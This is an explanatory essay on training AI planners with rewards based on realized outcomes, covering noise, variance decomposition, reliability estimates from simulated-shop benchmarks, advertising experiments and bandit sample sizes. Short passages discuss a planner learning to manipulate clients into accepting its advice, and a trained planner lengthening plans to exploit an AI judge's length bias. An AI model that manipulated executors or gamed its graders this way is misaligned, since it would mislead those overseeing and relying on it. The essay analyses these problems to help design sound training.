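# Training AI planners on realized outcomes: noise, delay and the number of executions needed

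## What it means to reward a plan by its result

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. It has recently succeeded mostly on tasks where a computer can check the output quickly, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that has to pass tests. No such check exists for a plan to launch a product, and the closest substitute is to launch the product and measure the profit six months later.

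In principle, an AI model that writes plans, the *planner*, can be trained on the measured results of those plans. The planner receives a brief, such as a description of a shop with its customers and stock, and writes a plan. The *executor*, which may be a firm, a group of people or another AI system, carries the plan out. An *execution* is one carrying-out of one plan, from start to measured result. The trainer turns that result into a score, the *outcome reward*, and uses it to adjust only the planner. The main alternative is *advance evaluation*, in which human judges, AI judges or a predictive model score the plan before anyone carries it out.

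Advance evaluation is comparatively fast and cheap, but it measures the judges' opinion of the plan. Outcome reward is based on the result the shop wants, though everything else that happened to the shop in those six months also affects that result. Whether training on outcomes can work depends largely on how strong those other effects are.

### Plans for others to choose from

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that advanced AI could consist of many services with bounded tasks rather than a single agent with its own goals. Planning is one of those services. To get good answers, Drexler would have diverse systems compete to propose alternatives while other systems look for flaws in them. For high-level strategy, he argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options, so humans can keep making the decisions without losing much.

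His worked example is engineering design, in which AI systems generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against objectives and constraints. Designs that pass screening and compare well with the alternatives may go into use, and experience from use can inform later designs. His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes the same division of labour by analogy with human institutions, where planning teams produce alternatives, decision-makers choose among them and separate units do the work. Neither account specifies how results should change the planner, and rewarding it for outcomes is one possible method.

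Drexler also points out that rejected advice produces no results, so a trainer who rewards advice for its results also rewards getting it accepted, even by manipulation. He proposes optimizing for results on the condition that the client applies the advice. Persuading the client then doesn't raise the expected reward, because the expected value of an outcome given an action doesn't depend on how probable the action was.

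Training can easily violate this condition. If executed plans usually make money and the trainer scores every rejected plan as zero, the planner drifts toward persuading the executor to accept its plans. Leaving rejected plans out of training only partly fixes this, because persuasive good plans still enter the data more often than other good plans. Having the executor carry out every plan it receives, or a random sample of them, avoids the problem.

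### Scoring before and scoring after

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used advance evaluation to train a language model to write research plans, without carrying out any of the plans. Another model extracted research goals from published papers and, for each goal, listed ten requirements that a valid plan should meet. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan against the list, and the reward depended mainly on the fraction of requirements the plan satisfied. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70 percent of the goals.

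Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a substitute for implementing the plan and observing the results, which they call the ideal evaluation but reject as slow, expensive and, in fields such as medicine, infeasible or unethical. They argue that their grader can be imperfect so long as its scores are directionally correct. That assumption is a concern, and the experts' preference doesn't test it, since the experts were also judging plans that nobody had executed. The grader also had at least one exploitable flaw. Early in the work, training made the plans much longer, which the team attributed partly to the known bias of AI judges toward long answers, and they had to impose a strict length limit.

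There is some evidence that judgments of research ideas go wrong when they are made before the ideas are carried out. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier expert reviews in which ideas from language models often looked convincing but proved ineffective once human researchers executed them. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study in which recruited researchers carried out both human and AI ideas, suggests using the empirical outcomes as rewards, or training a model to stand in for them because each execution takes so much effort, time and computing. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue more generally for learning from outcomes. They would keep human feedback where it rests on consequences, such as how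 a cake tastes, though that result comes much sooner than the result of a research project.

Si and colleagues trained a planner on outcomes, with computer experiments as the executions. The planner proposed ways to improve a piece of AI training code. A separate automated executor wrote the code for each idea, ran it on graphics processors and returned one number as the reward. In one of the two tasks, that number was the accuracy the modified code reached on a set of mathematics problems, or zero if the execution failed. Each round of training used 256 ideas. Over 40 rounds, or roughly 10,000 executions, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343.

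So a planner can improve when trained on outcome reward, at least with that many executions, but it is less clear what improved. The average idea still scored below the unmodified code's 0.480, apparently mostly because failed executions counted as zero. The score of the best idea in each round showed no clear upward trend. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often in execution, the reasoning became shorter as training went on, and the planner converged on a few simple proposals that reliably ran. The reward therefore partly reflected how easy an idea was to execute. Ease of execution is useful in a plan, but it depends on who executes it. When Si and colleagues had a different AI model implement ideas that one system had proposed, the share of successful executions on this task fell from 84 to 42 percent.

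### The update: one number for the whole plan

The usual way to turn a reward into a change in the planner is a *policy gradient*, a training method that makes outputs more likely in proportion to the reward they received. In REINFORCE, a basic version of the method, the update after one execution is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the brief, $y$ is the plan and $\theta$ stands for the planner's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The probability that the planner with weights $\theta$ answers brief $x$ with plan $y$ is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Researchers call $\pi_\theta$, the planner's rule for producing plans, the *policy*. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make plan $y$ more probable. The outcome reward is $r$, and the *baseline* $b$ is an expected result that the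 trainer subtracts from $r$ so that only the difference affects the weights. The positive number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

If the shop earned more than expected, $r-b$ is positive and the step makes the plan more likely next time. If it earned less, the step makes the plan less likely. A surplus of 20 moves the weights twice as far as a surplus of 10 would for the same plan.

A language model writes a plan in small pieces of text called tokens, and one could treat each token as a separate action. *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper on REINFORCE for language models, suggests treating the entire text as a single action when the reward arrives only at the end. This choice matters little for the basic update. Methods that lack an extra model for estimating value token by token apply the same reward to every token, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.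 If a launch plan has good prices and a bad hiring schedule, it receives a single reward, and the update makes both more likely or both less likely.

The six months of execution contribute no terms of their own to the gradient. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes the probability of a whole course of events as a product of the probabilities of the starting situation, the model's actions and the environment's responses. The model's weights appear only in the action probabilities, so the other factors vanish when one differentiates the logarithm. An AI agent that ran the shop itself would take hundreds of actions over the half-year, and training could in principle favour some of them over others. The planner acts only once, when it writes the plan, so a competitor's later sale or a manager who skips page four can affect the planner's training only by changing $r$.

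An execution may well leave a detailed record of weekly sales and complaints, but the update as written uses none of it. Si and colleagues list the use of richer signals from execution records as future work.

### What one result is made of

A single number can still be a good teacher if it mostly reflects the plan. To see how much it does, split its variance by cause. The law of total variance makes this exact: the variance of any quantity equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) applies the law to the return that follows an action in a given situation, which separates the spread within each action from the spread between the actions' expected returns. Adding the differences between situations gives three parts:

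$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid x]\big)}_{\omega^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\mid x}(\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,y])\big]}_{\tau^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid x,y)\big]}_{\sigma^2}$$

The first part, $\omega^2$, is the *situation variance*, which arises because some shops do better than others whatever plan they follow. The second, $\tau^2$, is the *between-plan variance*, the spread in the true average results of the plans the planner might write for the same brief. The *within-plan variance*, $\sigma^2$, is the variation in results when the same plan is carried out repeatedly in the same situation. Weather contributes to it, as does the executor's diligence unless the brief describes it.

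Only $\tau^2$ is signal. If a quantity doesn't depend on which plan the planner wrote, its product with the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the planner's possible plans. (This is also why a trainer can subtract a baseline without biasing the update.) How easy the shop is to run is such a quantity, so it doesn't affect the average update. Neither does luck, which by definition averages to zero for every plan. Over enough executions, the weights move only in response to the gap between a plan's true average and the average for all plans the planner might have written for that brief. The variance of that gap is $\tau^2$. The update points the right way on average, but any single update still includes the full effects of the situation and luck.

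Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, split variance into three similar parts, but for the gradient rather than the result. On a simulated humanoid robot, what happened after an action contributed far more variance than the choice of action, once they had subtracted a baseline for the situation. The comparison with a planner is loose, because what happened afterwards included the robot's own later actions. The situation contributed little in that simulator, but this doesn't show how much it would contribute in shops.

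$\tau$ depends as much on the current policy as on the market, because it measures the spread among the plans the planner now writes. In Si and colleagues' second task, two common ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. When a planner writes nearly the same plan every time, the trainer has little to compare, even though a plan it never writes might be much better.

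### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company uses a planner to write launch plans for shops. Each plan runs for six months and each execution costs 50 thousand dollars. The shops carry out whatever plan they receive, so persuasive writing earns nothing. The result is profit, in thousands of dollars. All the figures are invented:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---:|---:|
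| Situation: some shops are easier | ω = 40 | 1,600 |
| Plan: some plans are better | τ = 10 | 100 |
| Luck: same plan, same situation | σ = 30 | 900 |
| Single result | about 51 | 2,600 |

Differences in plan quality account for 100 of the 2,600 units of variance in results, just under 4 percent. That signal is still worth having, because a plan one standard deviation better than average brings in an extra $10,000 per launch, or $1 million over a hundred launches.

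Suppose a good plan, 10 better than average, goes to a shop on a quiet street that usually earns 40 less than others, and bad luck lowers its result by another 30. A weak plan, 10 worse than average, goes to a busy shop that usually earns 40 more than others, and good luck adds another 30. Each of these deviations is one standard deviation, so none is unusual on its own. The good plan finishes 60 below the overall average and the weak plan 60 above. If the baseline is that average, the update makes the good plan less likely and the weak plan more likely.

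The trainer can also estimate how much of a result is due to the plan. If a shop reports a profit 51 thousand dollars above average, which is one standard deviation of the raw results, the best linear estimate of the plan's share is 51 × 100 / 2,600, or about 2 thousand dollars. A baseline that forecast each shop's profit accurately could remove the 1,600 of variance that comes from the situation. The other 900 would remain because, by definition, it can't be predicted from the brief and the plan. The company could average it away over enough executions if it could afford them.

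## Measuring how much results vary when one plan is repeated

The shop example uses an invented value for luck, σ = 30. To measure a real value, one would have to carry out the same plan several times under comparable conditions and see how much the results vary. Companies have little reason to repeat a plan, because a second launch costs as much as the first and they would rather spend the money on a better plan. The nearest thing to a direct measurement comes from AI agents that run simulated shops, where a repeat takes only computing time.

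### Where the scatter comes from

Some of the variation comes from outside events, such as a street closure that hurts one shop or a recession that hurts all of them. An event like the recession, which shifts the results of every plan started in the same period, is called a *cohort shock*. A company that runs twenty launches at once can average out the effects of street closures but not those of a recession.

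Executors add their own variation, since two managers who follow the same plan will still hire different people. A more detailed plan can turn some of this noise (σ) into signal (τ), provided the executor follows it. For example, if the planner asks only for competitive pricing, the manager picks the price and its effects count as noise. If the planner specifies the price, those effects count toward τ, and the trainer can reward or punish them.

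Small early differences can also compound. A shop that grows by 1 percent a week is 30 percent larger after half a year, and one that grows by 2 percent a week is 67 percent larger. A late first delivery that slows growth slightly can therefore explain a large gap between two runs of the plan in month six, even if nothing else went wrong.

Then there is measurement error. Profit after six months depends on what the unsold stock is worth, and two accountants may value it differently.

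If outside events, execution and measurement act independently, their variances add up. Suppose events and execution each contribute a standard deviation of 20 to the shop's profit and measurement error contributes 10. Then σ is √(400 + 400 + 100) = 30. Halving the measurement error would only reduce σ to about 29, while halving the variation in execution would reduce it to about 24. Compounding makes these terms larger rather than adding another one, and it has more time to do so in a longer plan.

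### From repeated runs to a reliability

To estimate these quantities, a company could take several plans for the same brief, execute each of them $R$ times, and fit a one-way random-effects model:

$$s_{mr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \epsilon_{mr}$$

Here $s_{mr}$ is the result of plan $m$ in run $r$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. Plan $m$'s lasting advantage or disadvantage is $\alpha_m$, with variance $\tau^2$, and $\epsilon_{mr}$ is the difference between this run's result and the plan's own average, with variance $\sigma^2$. If each run is in a different, randomly chosen shop, $\epsilon_{mr}$ also includes the differences between shops, and its variance is $\sigma^2+\omega^2$.

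The estimate of $\sigma^2$ is the variance among the runs of one plan, averaged over plans. For $\tau^2$ one starts from the variance of the plans' average results. That is slightly too large, because an average of $R$ runs still contains some luck, so one subtracts it:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \operatorname{Var}(\bar s_m) - \hat\sigma^2/R$$

This sometimes comes out negative. Researchers then usually set it to zero, because the plans' averages differ by no more than luck alone would produce.

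The *single-run reliability*, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in single results that comes from lasting differences. Averaging over $k$ runs divides the luck by $k$ and raises the reliability:

$$\rho_1=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \rho_k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/k}=\frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

A reliability of 1 means that each plan gives the same result every time it is executed, and 0 means that the results contain no information about which plan is better. Reliability is also the expected correlation between the first and second results if the company executed every plan twice.

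In the invented example, with all runs in the same shop, $\rho_1$ is 100 / 1,000, or 0.10, and a five-run average reaches 0.36. With runs in randomly chosen shops the figures are 0.04 and 0.17. (How many runs a company needs before it can trust a ranking is a separate calculation, for the next section.)

### Fifteen AI models, one simulated shop

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) applies this analysis to AI models instead of plans. In its simulator, an AI agent starts a wholesale shop with $80,000 and trades across borders for 30 simulated days, alongside 60 scripted competitors. The agent picks products from supplier offers modelled on Alibaba.com listings, buys stock, sets prices, applies for permits and answers buyers. The score is the shop's final net worth, which is its cash plus a discounted value for unsold stock and money it is owed, minus its debts. Pan and colleagues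 ran each of 15 models ten times, using the same world seed (the number from which the simulator generates its market) for all 150 runs.

The results for eight of the models show how much one model's runs can differ:

| Model | Mean final net worth | Standard deviation over ten runs | Runs that kept the starting capital |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | 10 |
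| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | $34,141 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | $18,816 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | $36,729 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $89,423 | $50,974 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | $46,130 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | $27,897 | 0 |

Differences between models account for 64.8 percent of the variance in all 150 scores, and differences between runs of the same model account for 35.2 percent. The published means and standard deviations imply a standard deviation of about $38,800 between runs of the same model and about $50,300 between the models' true averages. Pan and colleagues estimate the reliability of a single run at 0.626. This is slightly below 64.8 percent because the raw split counts the chance variation remaining in each model's ten-run average as a difference between models, while the random-effects estimate subtracts it. The reliability rises to 0.893 for the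 average of five runs and 0.944 for the average of ten.

They also checked the ranking directly by splitting each model's ten runs at random into two sets of five and ranking the models separately on each set. Over 50,000 repetitions, the two rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.898, and the same three models ranked highest in both sets in 98.7 percent of the splits.

The estimate of 0.626 is imprecise because it comes from only fifteen models. The standard formula, which assumes normally distributed scores, gives a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.45 to 0.82. The formula also assumes that every model's scores vary equally, which seems not to hold here, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's standard deviation in the table is more than three times GPT-5.5's. Rewards based on a planner's results are likely to be similarly uneven, with risky plans producing much noisier rewards than cautious ones.

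These figures are encouraging for a benchmark but less so for training a planner, because reliability depends on how much the things being compared differ. The 15 models include some that kept their starting capital in all ten runs and some that lost part of it in all ten, and the best average is nine times the worst. Plans that one planner writes for one brief are likely to be much more alike. The averages of the top three models, for example, lie within about $24,000 of each other, and applying the formulas above to those three alone gives a negative $\hat\tau^2$, which means a reliability of zero. Choosing three models adjacent in the ranking is selective, but a trainer comparing plans that close together would learn almost nothing about their order from ten runs each.

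In one respect, the $38,800 is too high an estimate of σ. An agent in Business Arena chooses its own products and prices in each run, so ten runs of one model vary in their plans as well as their execution. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent had no cash left on day 19 and about $90,000 in stock, including two products that were hardly selling. It then liquidated the slow stock and rewrote its prices. If a separate planner had specified the purchases, the mistake of buying that stock would have been part of the plan and counted toward τ.

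In another respect, the measured variation is too low, because all runs faced the same generated market. A real company that repeats a launch next spring will meet different competitors and demand. Pan and colleagues say that their reliability holds only for the shared world and that other markets would need a separate test with several seeds. These runs cannot show which of the two errors is larger.

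### Fixed rules in changing markets

Some of Pan and colleagues' other tests come closer to repeating a plan. To check that the simulator rewards sensible behaviour, they wrote scripted strategies and ran competing versions on the same ten seeds. A scripted strategy's rules stay the same in every run, while each seed produces a different market.

One set of scripts differed in how the shop responds to incidents, such as trouble with a supplier or a shipping route. Net worth averaged $106,693 with active response and $103,106 when incidents were ignored, and active response did better in eight of the ten seeds. If the two rules were equally good, one or the other would still do better in at least eight of ten seeds about 11 percent of the time by chance, so this is only weak evidence for active response. A third rule, which acted on misleading signals, averaged $74,264 and did worse than ignoring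 incidents in all ten seeds.

So ten matched runs are enough to identify a terrible rule but can leave real doubt about whether a rule is slightly better. Most of the variants had similar results. Six of the seven incident rules that Pan and colleagues tested finished within $3,600 of each other, and three sensible ways of treating preferred suppliers finished within $1,000. These scripts differ in only one rule, so plans that differ throughout would presumably vary more. Still, τ among competent plans could be a few thousand dollars, while repeated runs of a single AI model in the same setting vary by tens of thousands.

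Both rules faced the same ten markets, so whatever a market did to both of them cancels out of the comparison. If the differences between active response and ignoring incidents are roughly normally distributed, an average gain of about $3,600 and eight wins in ten imply that the gain varied by only about $4,000 from seed to seed. A real company can't make this comparison, because it can't run the same six months again with another plan.

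### Same starting point, different runs

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removes almost all randomness from the environment. Its agents run online stores for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. Customers and suppliers follow fixed rules, so the same sequence of actions always leads to the same sales and supplier prices. Only the wording of the suppliers' messages varies, because a language model writes them. Eighteen models each ran the simulated year five times.

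The results still varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged ¥1,431,000 with a standard deviation of ¥314,000. Qwen3.7-Max averaged ¥165,000, but its runs ended with anywhere from ¥6,290 to ¥358,790, a factor of 57. Among the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the median ratio of best run to worst was 2.8. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs, both times on day 17, before any revenue had reached its accounts, but its other three runs did well enough that it averaged ¥702,000 across all five.

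A language model samples its answers, so two runs of the same model can end differently even in a deterministic market. Fan and colleagues argue that, in such a market, differences in outcome come from the agent's policy and not from chance. This is true of the market but a bit misleading about the agent, because the two runs are draws from one policy, and the difference between them would be noise to someone training on the final balance. For nine of the 18 models, the share of parcels sent by fast shipping differed by more than 30 percentage points between runs, which Fan and colleagues themselves attribute to sampling.

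The random-effects formulas, applied to the models' means and standard deviations, give a single-run reliability of about 0.69. This is close to the Business Arena figure, but it falls to about 0.46 without GPT-5.6 Sol, whose average is far above the other models'. GPT-5.5 alone accounts for more than half of the total within-model variance. With only five runs per model, one exceptional model or two early bankruptcies can change the estimate substantially.

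In both simulators the agent makes its own plan as it goes. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating execution from planning, because it gives the agent a written task and checks whether the agent carried it out. The tasks are office jobs in real business software, such as approving an expense claim in one program and recording the payment in another. Every run starts from the same software state. The score is the weighted share of checks that the final state passes.

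Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 in three runs of a task about a staff grievance. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 on an expense claim task, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times. The instructions and the software were the same each time, so the variation between runs comes from the executor.

Shi and colleagues attribute such gaps to early choices that are hard to undo. In one of their failed runs, Claude Opus 4.6 had to enter a company as a customer in accounting software. It also filled in the contact person's name, and the software created an individual customer instead. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to the wrong record, although the balance on screen looked correct. The check for the customer record was worth only 1 of the task's 33 points, but the agent also failed the checks that depended on it and lost 10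 points in total.

Shi and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the problem, and typical variation is smaller. For four models that attempted each task three times, the best of the three attempts scored on average about 8 percentage points higher than a single attempt. If scores on a task were normally distributed, that gap would correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 10 points between runs. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the distribution can't be normal when some models get the same score every time and others jump from 0.10 to 0.70.

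A firm that trains a planner could reduce this kind of variation with a more consistent executor. It couldn't do the same with customers.

### Evidence from advertising experiments

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online advertising experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on them. Each experiment compared individuals' purchases in a randomly chosen group that was shown an advertisement with those in a group that was not.

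Their representative retail campaign costs 14 cents per person. With a gross margin of 50 percent, the advertisement has to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a return of 25 percent on its cost. Average sales during the campaign are $7 per person, so 35 cents is an increase of 5 percent, which most retailers would be glad to have. But the standard deviation of sales between people is $75. Seeing the advertisement then explains this share of the variance in individual sales:

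$$R^2=\frac14\left(\frac{0.35}{75}\right)^2\approx 0.0000054$$

The factor of one quarter comes from showing the advertisement to half the people and not to the other half. With a million people in each group, an experimenter would usually detect that the advertisement had some effect, but with 100,000 they would miss the effect 74 percent of the time, even though the campaign is highly profitable.

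These numbers describe individual people, but one execution of an advertising plan is a whole campaign. Averaging over a million people removes most of the noise. With a million people in each group, the standard error of the difference in sales is 75 × √(2 / 1,000,000), or about 11 cents per person. At a 50 percent margin and a cost of 14 cents per person, the standard error of the campaign's return is about 38 percentage points. A campaign with a true return of 25 percent would have a measured return between about −50 and +100 percent in 95 percent of repeats.

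The real experiments had similar precision. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao report that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide, even after they used information such as people's earlier purchases to reduce the noise.

For an advertising planner, chance differences in who buys would alone give the reward from one campaign with two million people a standard deviation of perhaps 38 points. That would make it hard to detect a 25-point difference between two plans, which is enough to separate a good investment from one that breaks even. The 38 points don't include variation between seasons in how well the same advertisement works.

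Some plans may be easier to judge. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. A good launch plan for a product with no sales yet could change sales by far more than 5 percent. The campaigns they studied were also cheap per person, so even a very profitable one needed to change only a few people's behaviour. A plan to reorganize a whole business is meant to have a larger effect, but it produces one result instead of a million.

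### What trials of business advice can measure

Randomized trials of business advice or training give one programme to many firms, but they measure its average effect rather than σ. Researchers advise a random half of the firms and compare average profits between the halves. The spread of profits among the advised firms contains both σ² and ω², because some of those firms were always going to earn more than others. Researchers can't separate the two with a single follow-up survey. Profits from before the trial help, since they show some of the permanent differences between firms.

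The spread also depends on the type of advice. A trial in which every firm attends the same course comes fairly close to repeating one plan. If an adviser, human or AI, instead answers each owner's own questions, every firm receives a different plan, so the spread also includes τ².

When a trial repeats one programme at several sites, the estimated effects also vary more than the true effects, because each estimate contains sampling error. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 12 across sites, and each has a standard error of 10. The true effects then have a standard deviation of only √(144 − 100), or about 6.6. This is the same subtraction that turned the variance of plan averages into $\hat\tau^2$, and skipping it would make the programme's effect look nearly twice as variable across sites as it is. Even the corrected figure describes variation in the programme's average effect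 at each site, whereas a planner's reward would come from the results of single firms, which include each firm's luck.

### When a few executions dominate the mean

The $75 standard deviation in the advertising experiments comes largely from rare, large purchases. If each person either buys once, with probability $p$, or doesn't buy at all, and all purchases are the same size, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. To get a mean of $7 and a standard deviation of $75, one person in 116 has to spend about $810. Lewis and Rao mention cars as an extreme case, where an advertisement usually leads to no sale but occasionally leads to one worth tens of thousands of dollars.

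Business plans can behave the same way. Suppose plan A earns $1 million in one execution out of 50 and nothing in the rest, while plan B always earns $15,000. Plan A is better because it earns $20,000 on average. But if the company executes each plan 20 times, there is a 67 percent chance that plan A never succeeds. In that case, plan A would appear worthless, and its measured standard deviation would be zero although the true one is about $140,000. The reliability estimated with the random-effects model would be perfect, even though the plans would be ranked in the wrong order.

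Some distributions are worse because their variance is infinite. This happens when the probability of a result larger than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-a}$ with $a$ between 1 and 2, although the mean still exists. Any sample still has a finite standard deviation, but it tends to jump whenever a result exceeds all the earlier ones. Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many executions when the variance is finite, but eight times as many when $a = 1.5$. The company can't tell from a handful of executions which kind of distribution it has, because the results look unremarkable until the first very large one.

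Updates from plan A's results would be correct on average, but with a baseline of $15,000, 49 out of 50 would make plan A slightly less likely and the other would make it much more likely. Capping large rewards would limit how far a single execution can move the planner, but a cap of $500,000 would reduce plan A's average reward to $10,000, below plan B's, and the planner would learn to choose the worse plan.

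## Calculating how many executions it takes to rank plans

Suppose a company executes two plans $n$ times each and compares their average results. If single results of the two plans have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the difference between the averages has the standard error

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{n}}$$

When the plans are equally good, luck alone pushes this difference beyond 1.96 standard errors, in one direction or the other, 5 percent of the time. A company that names a winner only beyond that threshold is therefore testing at the conventional 5 percent level. Now suppose one plan really is better, by a gap Δ. The observed differences then scatter around Δ, and 80 percent of them are larger than Δ − 0.84 SE. To detect the gap 80 percent of the time, which statisticians call a *power* of 80 percent, the company needs Δ − 0.84 SE to be at least 1.96 SE. Solving for $n$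 gives the number of executions per plan:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

The gap is squared because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of executions. To detect a gap half as large, the company has to halve the standard error, which takes four times as many executions.

### Two launch plans

In the invented shop example, luck has a standard deviation of 30. Assume for now that the company has removed all differences between shops, so that luck is the only noise:

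| True gap (thousand dollars) | Chance that the better plan is ahead after one execution each | Executions per plan for 80% power |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 68% | 36 |
| 10 | 59% | 142 |
| 5 | 55% | 565 |

A gap of 10 is about typical here, because with τ = 10, half of all pairs of plans from the planner differ by less than 9.5. A quarter differ by less than 4.5, and detecting a gap of 4.5 would take about 700 executions per plan. If the company instead launches each plan in randomly chosen shops and doesn't adjust for differences between the shops, the variance of a single result rises from 900 to 2,500, and detecting a gap of 10 takes 392 executions per plan.

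Convincing a sceptic that one plan is better takes 142 executions of each. A company that only has to choose between them needs far fewer, because it can adopt whichever has the higher average. With a gap of 10, it would choose correctly 80 percent of the time after 13 executions of each plan, 95 percent after 49, and 99.7 percent after 142. But even 13 executions of each plan would require 26 launches, which at $50,000 each would cost $1.3 million.

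If each execution either succeeds or fails, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. According to the formula, separating a plan that succeeds 50 percent of the time from one that succeeds 55 percent of the time takes about 1,560 executions per plan. Separating 5 percent from 10 percent takes only about 430, because the variance is smaller when successes are rare.

Executing both plans equally often is slightly wasteful when one is riskier than the other. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, show that for normally distributed results the best split is in proportion to the standard deviations. For σ₁ = 60 and σ₂ = 20, the company should execute the risky plan three times as often as the other, which reduces the total number of executions by 20 percent. The reduction cannot exceed half. For success-or-failure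 results, they find that an uneven split saves almost nothing.

### Two pairs of models in Business Arena

The ten-run means and standard deviations that Pan and colleagues published for AI models running a simulated shop show how widely the cost can vary within one benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged $94,542 more than Claude Opus 4.8. Treating that gap and the published spreads as the true ones, the formula gives about 6 runs of each model. (With so few runs the spreads are uncertain too, and a t-test, which allows for this, would need about 7.)

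GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $4,663 more than Claude Fable 5, and separating the two would take about 1,225 runs each. That estimate is uncertain because the standard error of the gap after ten runs is about $18,400. The true gap could be several times larger, in which case far fewer runs would be enough, or Fable 5 could be the better model.

The formula requires the gap between the two plans, which is what the comparison is meant to find. It is more useful to enter the smallest gap that would change the company's decision. If the plans differ by less than that, it doesn't much matter which one the company adopts.

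### Avoiding bad plans, finding the best, ordering them all

With more than two plans, the cost depends heavily on the question. Take eight plans for one brief whose true averages, relative to the planner's overall average, are 14, 9, 5, 2, −2, −5, −9 and −14. This is roughly the spread one would expect from eight draws with τ = 10. Luck is again 30, and the company executes every plan equally often:

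| Goal, reached with at least 95% probability | Executions per plan | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not choosing either of the two worst plans | 12 | 96 |
| Choosing one of the two best plans | 70 | 560 |
| Choosing the best plan | 200 | 1,600 |
| Putting all eight in the right order | 850 | 6,800 |

These figures are slightly too high because they come from adding up the probabilities of the individual mistakes. Each goal needs more executions than the last because it depends on a smaller gap. The worst two plans are at least 23 below the best, the runner-up is 5 below the best, and some neighbours in the middle of the order differ by only 3.

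A company that wants one good plan out of eight doesn't need to rank the other seven. Training may not need that ranking either, since an update can combine many unreliable comparisons without establishing which plan is better in any one of them.

### Dropping plans along the way

Giving every plan 200 executions is wasteful when the worst is 28 below the best and can be ruled out with fewer. Finding the best option in as few trials as possible is called *best-arm identification*, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each arm pays out at random, and the player wants the arm with the highest average payout. Here an arm is a plan and a pull is an execution.

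In *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) first analyze executing every plan equally often, with results between 0 and 1. Their proof requires $(2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(2K/\delta)$ executions of each of $K$ plans to choose one within ε of the best, with a probability of error of at most δ. For eight plans that either succeed or fail, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5 percent risk of error, this is about 4,600 executions per plan. The number is high because the guarantee must hold for any set of success rates, including the worst case.

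*Successive elimination* improves on this. The company executes every remaining plan once per round and drops any plan whose average result is below the highest average by more than a safety margin. The margin shrinks as results accumulate, but slowly enough that the best plan is unlikely ever to be dropped. This removes clearly bad plans early while the company keeps testing close rivals. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total number of executions is proportional to the sum of 1/Δ² over the rivals, where Δ is the gap between each rival's expected outcome and the best plan's. With noise of standard deviation σ, the sum becomes that of σ²/Δ².

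No method can avoid this kind of sum. *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proves this for coins with unknown chances of heads. Suppose a method tosses one of the apparently worse coins only a few times. If that coin were actually the best and the others were unchanged, those few tosses would look much the same, so the method would still pick the old favourite too often and exceed its promised error rate. Every plausible rival therefore needs enough tosses to rule out that it is the best, and the number needed grows with 1/Δ². If the company will accept any coin within ε of the best, each coin adds at most about 1/ε² to the sum, however close it is to the best.

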